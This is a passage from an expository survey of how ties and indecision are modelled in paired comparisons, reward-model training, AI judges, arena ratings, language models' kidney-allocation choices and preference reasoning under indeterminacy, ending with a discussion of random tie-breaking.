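Chen and colleagues assume that evenly matched options tie half the time, which means *v* = 3 in the first model and *v* = 1 in the second. Each option then has a 25 per cent chance of winning in both models, but the models diverge as the gap between the options grows. The table uses a gap of 2 and gives A's share of the votes both with ties dropped and with each tie counted as half a vote for each side.

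| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's share, ties dropped | A's share, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, *v* = 3 | 71% | 25% | 4% | 94% | 83% |
| Davidson, *v* = 1 | 53% | 39% | 7% | 88% | 73% |

With *v* = 1, Davidson's formula gives the probabilities for a judge who makes two independent Bradley–Terry comparisons, each at half the gap, and calls a tie if they disagree. At a gap of 2, each comparison favours A 73 per cent of the time, so both favour A 53 per cent of the time and they disagree 39 per cent of the time. The formula therefore fits both a judge who sees no difference and one whose two standards conflict.

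The models also give different results when judges cannot declare a tie. Under the choice axiom, A's share is the one in the "ties dropped" column. In Rao and Kupper's model, the natural assumption is that the threshold vanishes and the judge follows whatever slight difference he perceives. A then gets 88 per cent, between the figures for dropping the ties and splitting them. In the kidney pilot, the majority's share in the forced group likewise lay between the coin group's shares with flips dropped and with flips split.

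If we treat the pilot's 15 questions as a single question with one gap, the coin group's totals imply a gap of 1.48 and a *v* of 2.6. With these values, Rao and Kupper's model predicts that the forced group would give the majority 81 per cent of its votes, while Davidson's predicts 89 per cent. This check is crude because the real questions had very different margins, but it fits the earlier sign that many people who asked for a coin had a slight lean.

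The "small difference" rule from the kidney study turns out to be Davidson's model with rescaled utilities. The softmax function turns that rule's scores into this probability of choosing A:

*e*^(*u*(A) − *u*(B)) / (*e*^(*u*(A) − *u*(B)) + *e*^(*u*(B) − *u*(A)) + *e*^λ).

Multiplying top and bottom by *e*^(*u*(A) + *u*(B)) turns this into Davidson's formula, with *a* = *e*^(2*u*(A)), *b* = *e*^(2*u*(B)) and 2*v* = *e*^λ. For λ = 0.5, *v* is 0.82 and two equally good patients tie 45 per cent of the time, as before. The 2 in the exponents of *a* and *b* is the same doubling that let the difference rules describe people more decisive than the standard logit could.

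This equivalence is a problem for the rule. The rule seems to describe a threshold on perception, but its formula satisfies the choice axiom, so on its own it predicts that dropping the coin flips does no harm. The pilot contradicted that prediction. McElfresh and colleagues needed the extra parameter *q* to describe forced answers.

Neither classical model allows for careless judges. Suppose some answers are random, spread evenly over "A", "B" and "tie". Real ties become rare as the gap grows, while careless ties stay equally common. In Rao and Kupper's model with *v* = 3, the chance of a tie is only 0.1 per cent at a gap of 8. If judges call ties on 5 per cent of such pairs, about 15 per cent of their answers are probably careless. Separating real ties from careless ones this way requires some pairs with an obvious winner.

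### Why near-ties are not transitive

Duncan Luce showed in 1956 that if "close enough" counts as a tie, ties are not transitive as exact equality is: A can tie with B, and B with C, without A tying with C. He imagined 401 cups of coffee. The first contains one cube of sugar and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five cubes. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker who likes one cube will call every cup a tie with the next but clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

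The same thing happens when verdicts are probabilistic. Suppose the rewards of nine drafts fall by 0.5 at each step. Under Rao and Kupper's model with *v* = 3, a tie is the most likely verdict between neighbouring drafts, at 48 per cent, and the better draft wins 35 per cent of the time. But the first draft beats the ninth 95 per cent of the time.

A developer who accepts every new version that ties with the previous one could therefore make a system much worse without ever seeing a clear loss. Comparing each version with the original as well would reveal the decline. A program that learns from ties also shouldn't treat each one as proof of exact equality, because the first and ninth drafts would then have to be equal.

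### Training on tied comparisons

To train a language model on human comparisons, engineers often first train a reward model to score responses, then adjust the language model to produce responses that score higher. They usually train the reward model by maximising the probability of the labellers' choices under the Bradley–Terry model. Labellers for conventional datasets must name a winner, so the reward model learns from ties as if they were preferences.

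Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pair of responses from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The dataset records the first as better. Ten reward models that another team trained on the data gave an average gap of 0.0027 between the two responses' scores.

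Liu and colleagues prove that forcing such choices can distort the learned rewards. They assume that labellers judge as in Rao and Kupper's model and pick at random when they would rather call a tie. On average, each tie then counts as half a vote for each response, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes learns gaps that are too small. With *v* = 3, a true gap of 2 becomes 1.61, and very small gaps shrink by about a quarter. No gap shrinks by more than log((1 + *v*²)/(2*v*)), which is 0.51 here. The responses keep their order, but smaller gaps carry less weight in training, which balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model.

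Liu and colleagues add a correction to the training objective to undo the distortion in datasets without ties. Whether it helps depends on their assumption that labellers pick at random when forced to choose between tied options, and the kidney pilot casts doubt on that assumption. If labellers instead follow a slight preference whenever they must choose, their forced answers fit Bradley–Terry exactly, and the correction would exaggerate the gaps between options.

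Liu and colleagues also tested training on explicit ties. The model that allowed for ties did better than plain Bradley–Terry, but open-source language models produced the labels. Liu and colleagues name the lack of human tie labels as their main limitation.

Chen and colleagues added ties to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. In DPO, the reward of a response is, up to a constant, β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under the original model. The engineer sets β. Training on "A beats B" raises A's reward relative to B's. Developers commonly discard ties before training. The Llama 3 and Qwen2 language model teams, for example, kept only pairs with a clear difference.

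Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model in DPO with each of its two classical extensions, Rao–Kupper and Davidson. Training on pairs labelled as wins still widens the reward gap between the two responses, but training on pairs labelled as ties pulls it towards zero. The pull is stronger with Rao–Kupper, at 0.67 for a gap of 2, compared with 0.23 with Davidson, on a scale where the strongest push in ordinary DPO is 1.

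For the translation experiments, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They treated the highest- and lowest-scoring translations as a pair with a clear preference, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as tied.

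Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better response labelled as the winner, made the results worse, which supports the usual practice of discarding them. The two new versions of DPO, also trained with the tied pairs, performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and their models stayed closer to the original model.

Discarding ties from the training data evidently does not leave a model neutral about them. On unseen pairs, ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs with β = 0.1 gave tied translations an average gap of 0.7, but with a standard deviation of 13.2. Large positive and negative gaps cancelled out in the average, and the model was usually almost certain that one of two near-equal translations was better. With the Rao–Kupper version, the standard deviation was 1.3. Under Rao and Kupper's rule for classifying pairs, this version recognised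 72 per cent of tied pairs, up from 33 per cent, although its accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87 to 75 per cent.

No person judged these pairs to be tied. Two translations can get the same automatic score when one is accurate but clumsy and the other is fluent but incomplete. Training on that pair as a tie would teach the model to ignore the difference, though a reader might find the choice hard because accuracy and fluency both matter.

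### How reward models treat equally good answers

A reward model scores each response to many decimal places, so it rarely produces an exact tie. A benchmark therefore has to test whether the differences between the scores of equally good answers are small enough. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts for this purpose, under the name Ties. One asks for a colour of the rainbow, a question with seven correct answers and many wrong ones.

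The score is a weighted combination of two tests:

1. Every correct answer must score higher than every wrong answer.
2. The margin between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the difference between the highest and lowest correct answers.

Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6, "blue" 4.4 and the wrong answer "brown" 3.0. The model passes both tests because all the correct answers score higher than "brown", and they differ by at most 0.6, which is less than the 1.4 gap between "blue" and "brown". If "red" scored 8.0, the correct answers would differ by up to 3.6 and the model would fail the second test.

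The table gives some of the scores that Malik and colleagues report, out of 100. Developers have since released more capable models.

| Model | Ties | Average of all six parts |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| PGRM | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork Reward V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork Reward V2, Qwen3 4B | 67.4 | 75.5 |
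| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The model with the best average score is well behind the leader on ties, so handling ties is partly a separate skill. Training data can make a large difference. Reward models that Malik and colleagues built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 62.4 and 56.0 on ties when trained on either of two datasets alone, and 87.6 when trained on both. These scores come from the best of several training runs, so luck and tuning may account for part of the increase.

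A language model trained on these rewards may stop giving varied answers even if the rewards pass the test. Liu and colleagues give a formula for the theoretical optimum, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(reward/β), where β is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the original model, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, the difference of 0.4 between "red" and "green" multiplies the odds of "red" over "green" by *e*⁴, or about 55. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model would give "red" in 98 per cent of the cases where it gave one of the two. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction. Preserving a tie requires rewards that differ by only a small fraction of β, which is a much stricter condition than the benchmark's.

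### When an AI judge calls a tie

An AI judge can grade responses one at a time or compare them directly. Malik and colleagues found that language models grading responses from 1 to 10 tend to give several the same grade. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asks whether such ties mean the judge can't tell the responses apart.

GPT-5, used as a judge, scored responses to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. It used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100, and two thirds of the pairs compared had equal scores. For 99 per cent of prompts, the top response shared its score with at least one other, so picking the best response often meant picking at random among those tied.

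Landesberg then took 7,000 pairs and checked the separate scores against the same judge's direct comparisons, in which it could answer "tie". The judge gave equal scores to 59.8 per cent of pairs but declared a tie in only 3.9 per cent of direct comparisons. Recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random picking that the judge achieves, rose from 21.1 per cent with separate scores to 61.2 per cent with direct comparison. On 3,662 pairs, the scores were equal although the reference labels favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared these pairs directly, it named a winner in 97.9 per cent of them, with an accuracy of 78.5 per cent. The judge could therefore detect differences between many of the responses it had scored equally.

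These pairs don't test how the judge handles real ties, because every pair had a winner in the reference labels. In Landesberg's main dataset, the reference labels tied on 16.1 per cent of pairs. The samples differ, but a judge that calls a tie only 3.9 per cent of the time probably picks a winner in some pairs that are really tied. The 7,000 pairs also included 500 with a deliberately unhelpful response, which raised the recovery figure. In stricter tests that used four responses per prompt and accounted for the computation used, full pairwise comparison did worse than scoring each response separately.

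Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated direct comparisons and reached a less favourable view of them. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each judged 29 pairs of deliberately close responses 50 times. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. The figure exceeded 20 per cent on 28 per cent of the questions and reached 56 per cent on one. It couldn't pass 50 per cent with only two possible verdicts, so some of the verdicts on that question must have been ties. People gave unusual answers at a similar rate, 12 to 14 per cent, on the controversial kidney pairs, although the tasks have little in common.

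The judges also graded each response separately on a ten-point scale, and the average grades differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that asking a judge to pick a winner can turn a weak or non-existent preference into an unstable verdict. Landesberg's results suggest caution, because equal grades on a coarse scale are poor evidence of equal quality. Most of the responses in Yagubyan's study also scored above 9, which left little room for differences to show. About a third of the questions produced the same verdict all 50 times, which would almost never happen with coin flips. On those questions, the judge either detected a difference that the grades didn't reflect or had a consistent bias.

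Yagubyan varied the order of the responses between trials, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for a particular position. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. On average, a majority vote needed 11 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of matching the verdict from all 50. For pairs that are really tied, however, more votes only show which response the judge is biased towards. A majority vote should therefore be reported with the vote split.

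Instructions can also make a judge call too many ties. Judges often favour an answer that displays citations, even if the citations add nothing, and a common remedy is to tell them to ignore presentation. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested this remedy on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. They used several kinds of pairs, for which a tie means different things:

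- The answers have the same content, but one displays citations. A tie is correct.
- The plain answer is slightly more specific. Human annotators rarely agreed that it was better, so a tie is reasonable.
- Both answers reach the same correct conclusion, but the one with citations omits a step of the supporting evidence. Two annotators independently preferred the plain answer in 91 of 100 such pairs, so a tie is usually a mistake.
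- One answer is simply wrong. These pairs provide the obvious winners needed to detect errors.

Without special instructions, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations in 85.8 per cent of the pairs with identical content from one dataset, compared with 50.9 per cent for Claude and 47.2 per cent for DeepSeek. When the answer with citations was slightly less specific than the other, GPT-5.5 still chose it 50.5 per cent of the time. Stronger instructions reduced this figure to zero, and accuracy on pairs with a wrong answer stayed at 93 per cent or higher.

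As the instructions became stronger, the judges mistakenly called more of the pairs with a missing step ties. This began before the strictest instruction, which Zhao and colleagues included as a stress test. A developer who checked only identical answers and plainly wrong ones would miss this error.

Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost distinctions by splitting the task in two. A first call rewrites both answers in a standard form without citation formatting, and a second call compares the results. In the settings they report, this procedure chose the better plain answer 96.5 to 100 per cent of the time. Part of that success may come from the standard form itself, which records whether the supporting evidence is complete, because the researchers made the answers differ in that respect. The rewriting might preserve other kinds of moderate difference less reliably.

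### Draws between models

Arena websites such as Chatbot Arena turn users' verdicts into ratings of models, often with methods from chess. In the Elo system, a draw moves the two ratings closer together. If a model rated 1200 draws with one rated 1000, the stronger model scores 0.5 against an expected score of 0.76. With an adjustment factor of 32, it loses about eight rating points and the weaker model gains the same number.

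This makes sense if a draw is evidence that two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that a draw is more often a sign of an easy question. If a user asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris.

They tested this on three arena datasets with about 160,000 comparisons in total, of which 30 to 40 per cent were draws. Four rating systems predicted each result before using it to update the ratings. Skipping the updates for draws improved accuracy by an average of 0.5 to 3 per cent in relative terms, depending on the system, even though draws still counted among the results to predict. Skipping the same number of updates at random brought no such gain. The improvement is consistent but small. On one dataset, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9 to 45.0 per cent.

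Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly rarer among the most unequal pairs, with ratios of 0.89 to 0.96.

The last finding is weaker evidence against the usual interpretation than it seems. A difference of 200 Elo points is a log-strength gap of only 1.15. If equal models draw 35 per cent of the time, Davidson's model predicts that models 200 points apart still draw 32 per cent of the time, a ratio of 0.90. If the most unequal pairs in the data were about that far apart, the effect should be small even if draws do depend on relative strength. The effect of easy questions is harder to fit into Davidson's model, which uses the same *v*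 for every question. A rating system could use a larger *v* for easy questions, so that a draw on these questions would hardly change the ratings.

Tang and colleagues improved predictions by ignoring ties, whereas Chen and colleagues found a use for them in training. These results are compatible because a tie can be strong evidence about two answers but weak evidence about the models that gave them. When two models both answer "Paris", a reward model should learn from the tie, but the two models might still differ greatly on a harder question.

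## What language models do when they may answer that they cannot decide

Researchers first looked for indecision in language models by checking whether their answers varied. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents the MoralChoice survey, which asked 28 models to pick one of two actions in hundreds of moral scenarios, wording each question several ways. In the ambiguous scenarios, most models spread their answers between the two actions, but several large commercial models had firm preferences and largely agreed with one another. The models could not answer that they were undecided, so the results couldn't distinguish a tie between the actions from confusion caused by the changes in wording.

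Dickerson and colleagues gave nine language models the 14 kidney questions they had taken from McElfresh and colleagues, first as forced choices and then with "Flip a coin" as a third answer. In each of the 60 runs, the questions followed the order used for the human participants, and the model's earlier answers stayed in view. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

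### Forced answers hardly vary

When forced to choose, people gave the kidney to the less popular patient in 17.3 per cent of answers. The table shows how often each model gave an answer other than its usual one, and on how many of the 14 questions the patient it usually chose changed when the researchers altered the prompt.

| Model | Answers against its own majority | Changed when patient B came first | Changed when asked separately |
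|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.2% | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.2% | 5 | 5 |

GPT-4o's percentage is doubtful, because the paper's question-by-question results show that it departed from its usual answer only once in 840. The summary leaves out Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose detailed results come to 6 or 7 per cent.

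These percentages measure consistency, and a model can be consistent while disagreeing with most people. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a patient with one dependant over an otherwise identical patient with two in 92 per cent of runs, although most people favour the patient with more dependants. If it had chosen the patient with one dependant in every run, its score on that question would have been zero.

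On another question, patient A has one dependant and one drink a day, and patient B has two dependants and two drinks a day. Llama and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose A in all 60 runs, while GPT-4o and Gemma chose B in all 60. Each model behaved like a person with a settled view, but together they resembled the divided group described earlier.

Running one prompt 60 times can also miss indecision that a small change to the prompt exposes. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient on five of the 14 questions when the researchers described patient B first. For every model, nearly all the changes came on questions where the patients had different numbers of dependants. The models' preferences on age and drinking stayed the same under almost any rearrangement.

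The clearest case of hidden indecision comes from a second experiment, in which the models compared eight kinds of patient. Each patient was young or old, drank rarely or heavily, and was either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers varied which patient came first. When asked each question separately, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave completely consistent answers. But between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker of equal health, both models always chose whoever appeared as "Patient A", so the label worked as a tie-breaker. A hospital that asked 60 times in the same layout would get 60 identical recommendations and have no reason to suspect that the order of the patients had determined them.

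Changing the temperature made little difference to the forced choices. Most models appear to reverse their choice on the same two questions at temperatures of 0 and 2, but this is more likely a labelling error than a real reversal, because swapping the results for the two questions makes the published figures almost identical to those for temperature 1.

### When a coin flip is available

People in the kidney pilot chose to flip a coin for 30 per cent of their answers, but Dickerson and colleagues found that the models rarely did. Their chart shows each model's rate without exact figures, though their text describes some of the pattern. At temperatures of 0 and 2, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 never flipped, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o flipped at least occasionally. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o almost always flipped at temperature 2, but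 those flips are poor evidence of indecision because both models also produced a lot of gibberish at that setting, and the researchers resampled until a clear decision appeared.

Three models chose to flip a coin slightly more often when the researchers asked each question separately. Asked this way, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the coin every time on two of the questions where the patients differed only in how much they drank, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 each did so on one. When they had to choose a patient on questions of this kind, all three had given the kidney to the lighter drinker in at least 98 per cent of runs. Similarly, many people in the pilot who wanted a coin flip probably leaned towards one patient.

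The same result suggests that a model's earlier answers influence whether it declines. A model that has named a patient several times in a conversation may follow that pattern and name another. That would fit the finding that coin flips increased slightly when the earlier questions were absent, though Dickerson and colleagues did not test the mechanism.

A model might also avoid "Flip a coin" because the phrase sounds like an improper way to allocate a kidney. Dickerson and colleagues therefore replaced it, in separate trials, with the four other answers listed earlier, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney". They still concluded that language models express much less indecision than people, so the coin-flip wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

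However, these answers do not suit every pair equally well. "Both patients are too similar" plausibly describes two 32-year-olds who differ by one drink a day, but it is false of an 18-year-old and a 55-year-old. "I need more information" is reasonable for any pair, since the descriptions mention only three features. "Neither patient deserves the kidney" is a harsh judgement that even an undecided chooser might refuse to make. If a model used one answer more often than another, the reason could be what the answers claim rather than how undecided the model was.

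None of the 14 pairs is an exact tie. If youth, light drinking and dependants all count in a patient's favour, then in ten of the pairs one patient is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. The features conflict in only the other four. Naming a patient in the first ten is therefore not obviously a mistake. People who flipped a coin in those pairs may have considered the difference too small, or thought that drinking and age should not count at all. The kidney questions can show that models are more decisive than people, but not that the models should have been undecided.

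A media release from Harvard's Ash Center describes a study of harder dilemmas, called "tragic tradeoffs", in which both options involve a real moral loss. Four models all chose the same option in nearly 87 per cent of these trials, and they consistently favoured worker safety over aims such as environmental protection or vocational training. If each model had chosen by flipping a fair coin, all four would have agreed only one time in eight. The models still reported that the choices were difficult, and the researchers describe them as "shedding crocodile tears".

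The agreement is strong evidence that the models were not choosing at random, but it does not justify the accusation of false distress. That accusation relies on a contrast with people, who according to the release choose roughly at random when they are truly undecided. But people can find a choice difficult without being undecided. A person can think that worker safety matters more, and choose it every time, while regretting what they give up. Boerstler and colleagues' participants mostly kept to their answers even on controversial kidney pairs. The models' reports of difficulty may still be empty, since a model could have learned to describe any dilemma that way. Finding out would require checking whether reported difficulty predicts anything else, such as how easily a small change in the options reverses the choice.

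### Questions that the stated preferences do not settle

Testing whether a model declines to answer when it should requires questions whose right answer is "this can't be determined". Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) wrote such questions for *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They gave four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open-weight OSS-120B) a description of somebody's preferences and asked what followed from it. A question is "determined" if the stated preferences settle the answer and "undetermined" otherwise.

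The person whose preferences the model reads may know exactly what they would choose, but the model lacks the information to say what that is. It should decline for the same reason as the doctor who needs a test result.

Suppose someone ranks a bicycle first, a tent second, a stove third and a lamp fourth as prizes. Would they rather have the bicycle and the lamp, or the tent and the stove? Hosseini and colleagues compare such bundles with a standard test, under which one bundle is at least as good as another if every item in the second can be paired with an item in the first that ranks at least as high, using each item only once.

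1. To show that the bicycle and lamp are at least as good, pair the tent with the bicycle, which ranks higher. The stove then has only the lamp left, which ranks lower, and pairing them the other way leaves the tent with the lamp. The test fails.
2. To show that the tent and stove are at least as good, the bicycle needs a partner that ranks at least as high. Neither item does, so the test fails again.

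The ranking therefore doesn't determine which bundle the person prefers. If the prizes are worth 10, 8, 7 and 1 to them, in ranked order, and the values add up, the tent and stove win by 15 to 11. If the values are instead 10, 3, 2 and 1, the bicycle and lamp win by 11 to 5. The ranking does show that the person prefers the bicycle and stove to the tent and lamp, because they rank the bicycle above the tent and the stove above the lamp.

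On nearly every undetermined pair of this kind, all four models chose the bundle with the best single item. In the example, they would choose the bicycle and the lamp. This rule is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order. It compares the best items first, and the next-best only if the best are equal. Some people may choose this way, but nothing in the ranking shows that this person does. The models followed the rule even when one bundle held a single top item and the other held 20 lower-ranked ones.

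Only a few responses called the rule an assumption. The rest applied it without saying so, so a user could not have told that the model had guessed. Hosseini and colleagues marked a response as wrong even if it stated its assumption. This may seem strict, because "if the best item matters most, then the first bundle" is a helpful reply. Counting such replies as correct barely changed the gap between determined and undetermined questions.

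The gap was smallest when the model had to give the rank of an item missing from the list, since the absence is easy to notice. It was largest for comparisons, where every item appears and the model must work out that no answer follows. In several settings, accuracy on undetermined questions was close to zero.

Hosseini and colleagues then let the models write and run programs. On determined questions, this removed the errors that came from long lists of preferences. On the undetermined bundle questions, every answer was wrong, because the models wrote the best-item rule into their programs, and with it a mistaken assumption about what the ranking implies.

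### Declaring a pair incomparable when it is not

Models can also decline to decide when the stated preferences determine the answer. Suppose someone prefers tea to juice and juice to water. If their preferences are transitive, they also prefer tea to water. If you learn only that they also prefer milk to lemonade, you still cannot tell whether they prefer tea or milk, because no chain of preferences connects the two.

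The models split into two pairs. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to search for a chain, give up too early and call the items incomparable. They scored well on undetermined questions and badly on determined ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often committed themselves when no chain existed. They sometimes rejected the preferences as badly specified and sometimes used a makeshift rule, such as counting how many items each option was stated to beat. That rule would rank tea above milk, because tea beats two drinks directly and milk beats one.

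High accuracy on undetermined questions does not by itself show that a model recognises them, because a model that answered "incomparable" to everything would get them all right. Hosseini and colleagues control for this by writing determined and undetermined questions about the same sets of preferences, so a model that declines too often gets determined questions wrong. The kidney experiment has no equivalent control, because nobody can say which of its questions should be settled by a coin flip.

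### What an extra answer changes

With the questions described so far, the models had to point out unprompted that a question had no answer. Hosseini and colleagues also tried adding "if known" to the end of the prompt and, separately, offering a list of answers that included "there is not enough information to decide". Depending on the task, both changes could help the models report that a question had no answer, and the list helped more.

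The improvement was uneven. On the questions about chains, the list made Gemini 2.5 Pro better at spotting undetermined pairs, but it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose "not enough information" when a chain settled the answer.

A hypothetical example shows why both kinds of question matter. Suppose that adding the option raises a model's use of "not enough information" from 20 to 70 per cent on undetermined questions. If the model still never gives that answer on determined questions, it has become much better at separating the two kinds. If its use of the answer on determined questions rises from zero to 50 per cent, the model has mostly become more likely to give that answer to any question.

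A second group of tasks provides complete information but sometimes has no solution because of ties. Suppose a school must pair two students with two tutors, and all four are indifferent between their possible partners. An arrangement is "super-stable" if no student and tutor who are not paired with each other would be at least as happy together as with their assigned partners. Every arrangement fails this test, because each student would be just as happy with the other tutor, and that tutor would be just as happy with the student. A weaker standard rejects an arrangement only if such a student and tutor would both be strictly happier together, so every arrangement meets it.

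The effect of an extra answer in these tasks depended on what the model had to do:

- When the models had to construct an arrangement, permission to reply that none existed helped them to recognise impossible problems. But they also began to declare solvable problems impossible.
- When they had to pick from four or five ready-made arrangements, no model chose "none of the above" on a solvable problem. On impossible ones the models chose it too seldom, and nearly all their mistakes were arrangements that met a weaker standard than the one requested.

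The same models thus declined too often when they had to build a solution and too seldom when they chose from a menu. This may be because building a solution is laborious and saying "none exists" avoids the work, whereas a menu always contains something that looks acceptable. That explanation is a guess, but the reversal makes it hard to describe a model as decisive or indecisive in general. The AI judges that Zhao and colleagues tested also changed their behavior, calling too many ties once their instructions became strict.

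Declining too early can also prevent correction. Hosseini and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B what was wrong with their first arrangement and let them try again up to twice. This helped considerably in problems about exchanging goods, where the models usually proposed an arrangement. It barely helped in the pairing problems, where they tended to say at the start that no solution existed, so there was no arrangement to correct.

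### Why models so often choose

Hosseini and colleagues suspect that models learn to treat problems as having an answer because nearly all their training problems do. Training that never rewards "this can't be determined" does little to encourage that response. The idea is plausible, but neither they nor Dickerson and colleagues compared a model before and after such training, so their results can't show how much it contributes. Dickerson and colleagues did find that models which had never used the coin began to use it after further training on human choices about kidney allocation. The models were therefore capable of using it, but this doesn't show why they hadn't before.

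The evidence for format effects is more direct, because both sets of researchers changed the layout or the available answers while keeping the underlying question the same. The models' preferences changed with the order of the patients, their use of coin flips depended on whether earlier questions were present, and their reports of missing information depended on the list of answers. But format can't explain everything, because the models' choices about age and drinking hardly changed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the same preferred patient on all 14 kidney questions whatever the researchers rearranged.

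A real preference, meaning a lasting disposition to favour one kind of patient, should produce that sort of stability. A model whose choice follows the label "Patient A" has no preference between the patients. Two further tests would help with the cases in between. The first is to describe two identical patients, because only the layout could produce a consistent choice between them. The second is the small-improvement test described earlier. If a model slightly prefers patient A, a modest improvement to B should reverse its choice, and the size of the improvement needed would measure the strength of the preference. The 14 kidney questions contain no identical pairs and no graded series of improvements.

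A model may also fail to detect that the options are tied or that the question has no answer. The bundle questions are good evidence of this, because they have a right answer and the models missed it even when they could write programs. But a model that answers wrongly may instead have detected the problem and chosen anyway because the prompt seemed to require a choice. This is the more likely explanation when a "not enough information" option improves accuracy on undetermined questions without reducing it on determined ones, since the model could evidently tell the two apart once it had an easy way to report the difference.

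The two kinds of problem that Hosseini and colleagues studied also needed different remedies. Running code improved performance on the matching tasks but did not remove the bundle errors. An explicit option to decline helped when information was missing, but when models had to construct arrangements, it mostly replaced one error with another. Few-shot examples (a handful of solved problems placed in the prompt) and instructions not to make assumptions did not reliably fix either kind of problem. This suggests that the mistakes do not all come from a single habit of always answering, because the same remedy would then be expected to reduce them all.

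## Breaking ties at random

An AI system that recognises a tie may still have to name one option, because the kidney won't keep. It can break the tie at random in four steps:

1. Score the options and find the best one.
2. Collect every option that scores within a stated margin of the best.
3. Number these options and draw one, giving each the same probability.
4. Record the scores, the margin, the numbering and the draw.

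Suppose four patients score 10, 9.8, 9.6 and 9.2, and the hospital's margin is 0.5. The first three enter the draw, each with a one-third chance. The fourth is within 0.5 of the third but not of the best, so stays out. Measuring from the best option prevents a chain of near-ties from letting in worse and worse options. If the scores are right, this draw loses an average of 0.2 points compared with choosing the best patient, and no draw can lose more than the margin.

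The hospital should fix the margin and the numbering before anyone draws. Otherwise an official who dislikes the result could widen the margin and draw again. Any margin has a sharp cutoff, since a patient who scores 9.5 gets a chance and one who scores 9.49 gets none. Having no margin is harsher, though, because a patient who is 0.01 behind the top scorer then gets no chance.

Sampling from a language model at temperature 1 is also random, but it isn't tie-breaking. If the model gives A a probability of 90 per cent and B 10 per cent, it answers B one time in ten, even though the options are far from tied. If those probabilities match how often each answer is correct, always answering A is right 90 per cent of the time and sampling only 82 per cent. At 55 to 45, which a hospital might well count as a tie, sampling still chooses A ten percentage points more often than B. Sampling makes more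 sense for a model that is meant to reproduce a spread of human votes.

Lowering the temperature to zero removes the randomness, but ties are then settled by something nobody chose. Python's built-in function for finding a maximum returns the first of several equal values, so a program that lists patients alphabetically by surname resolves every exact tie in favour of the patient listed first. Language models have hidden tie-breakers too. Two of them gave the kidney to whichever patient was labelled "Patient A". In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick uniformly from "left, right, up, down, fire" and found that they favoured "up", the third word. When the list began "up, down, left, right", they favoured "left" and "right", now the third and fourth words.

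### Reasons for using chance

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing, which is taking an option you have a reason to prefer, from picking, which is taking one when you have no such reason but would rather have one of the options than none. Shoppers pick when they take one of several identical tins of soup from a shelf. People often pick without being irrational. The donkey in the old story, which starves between two equal piles of hay, has no reason to prefer either pile but has a very good reason to eat one of them.

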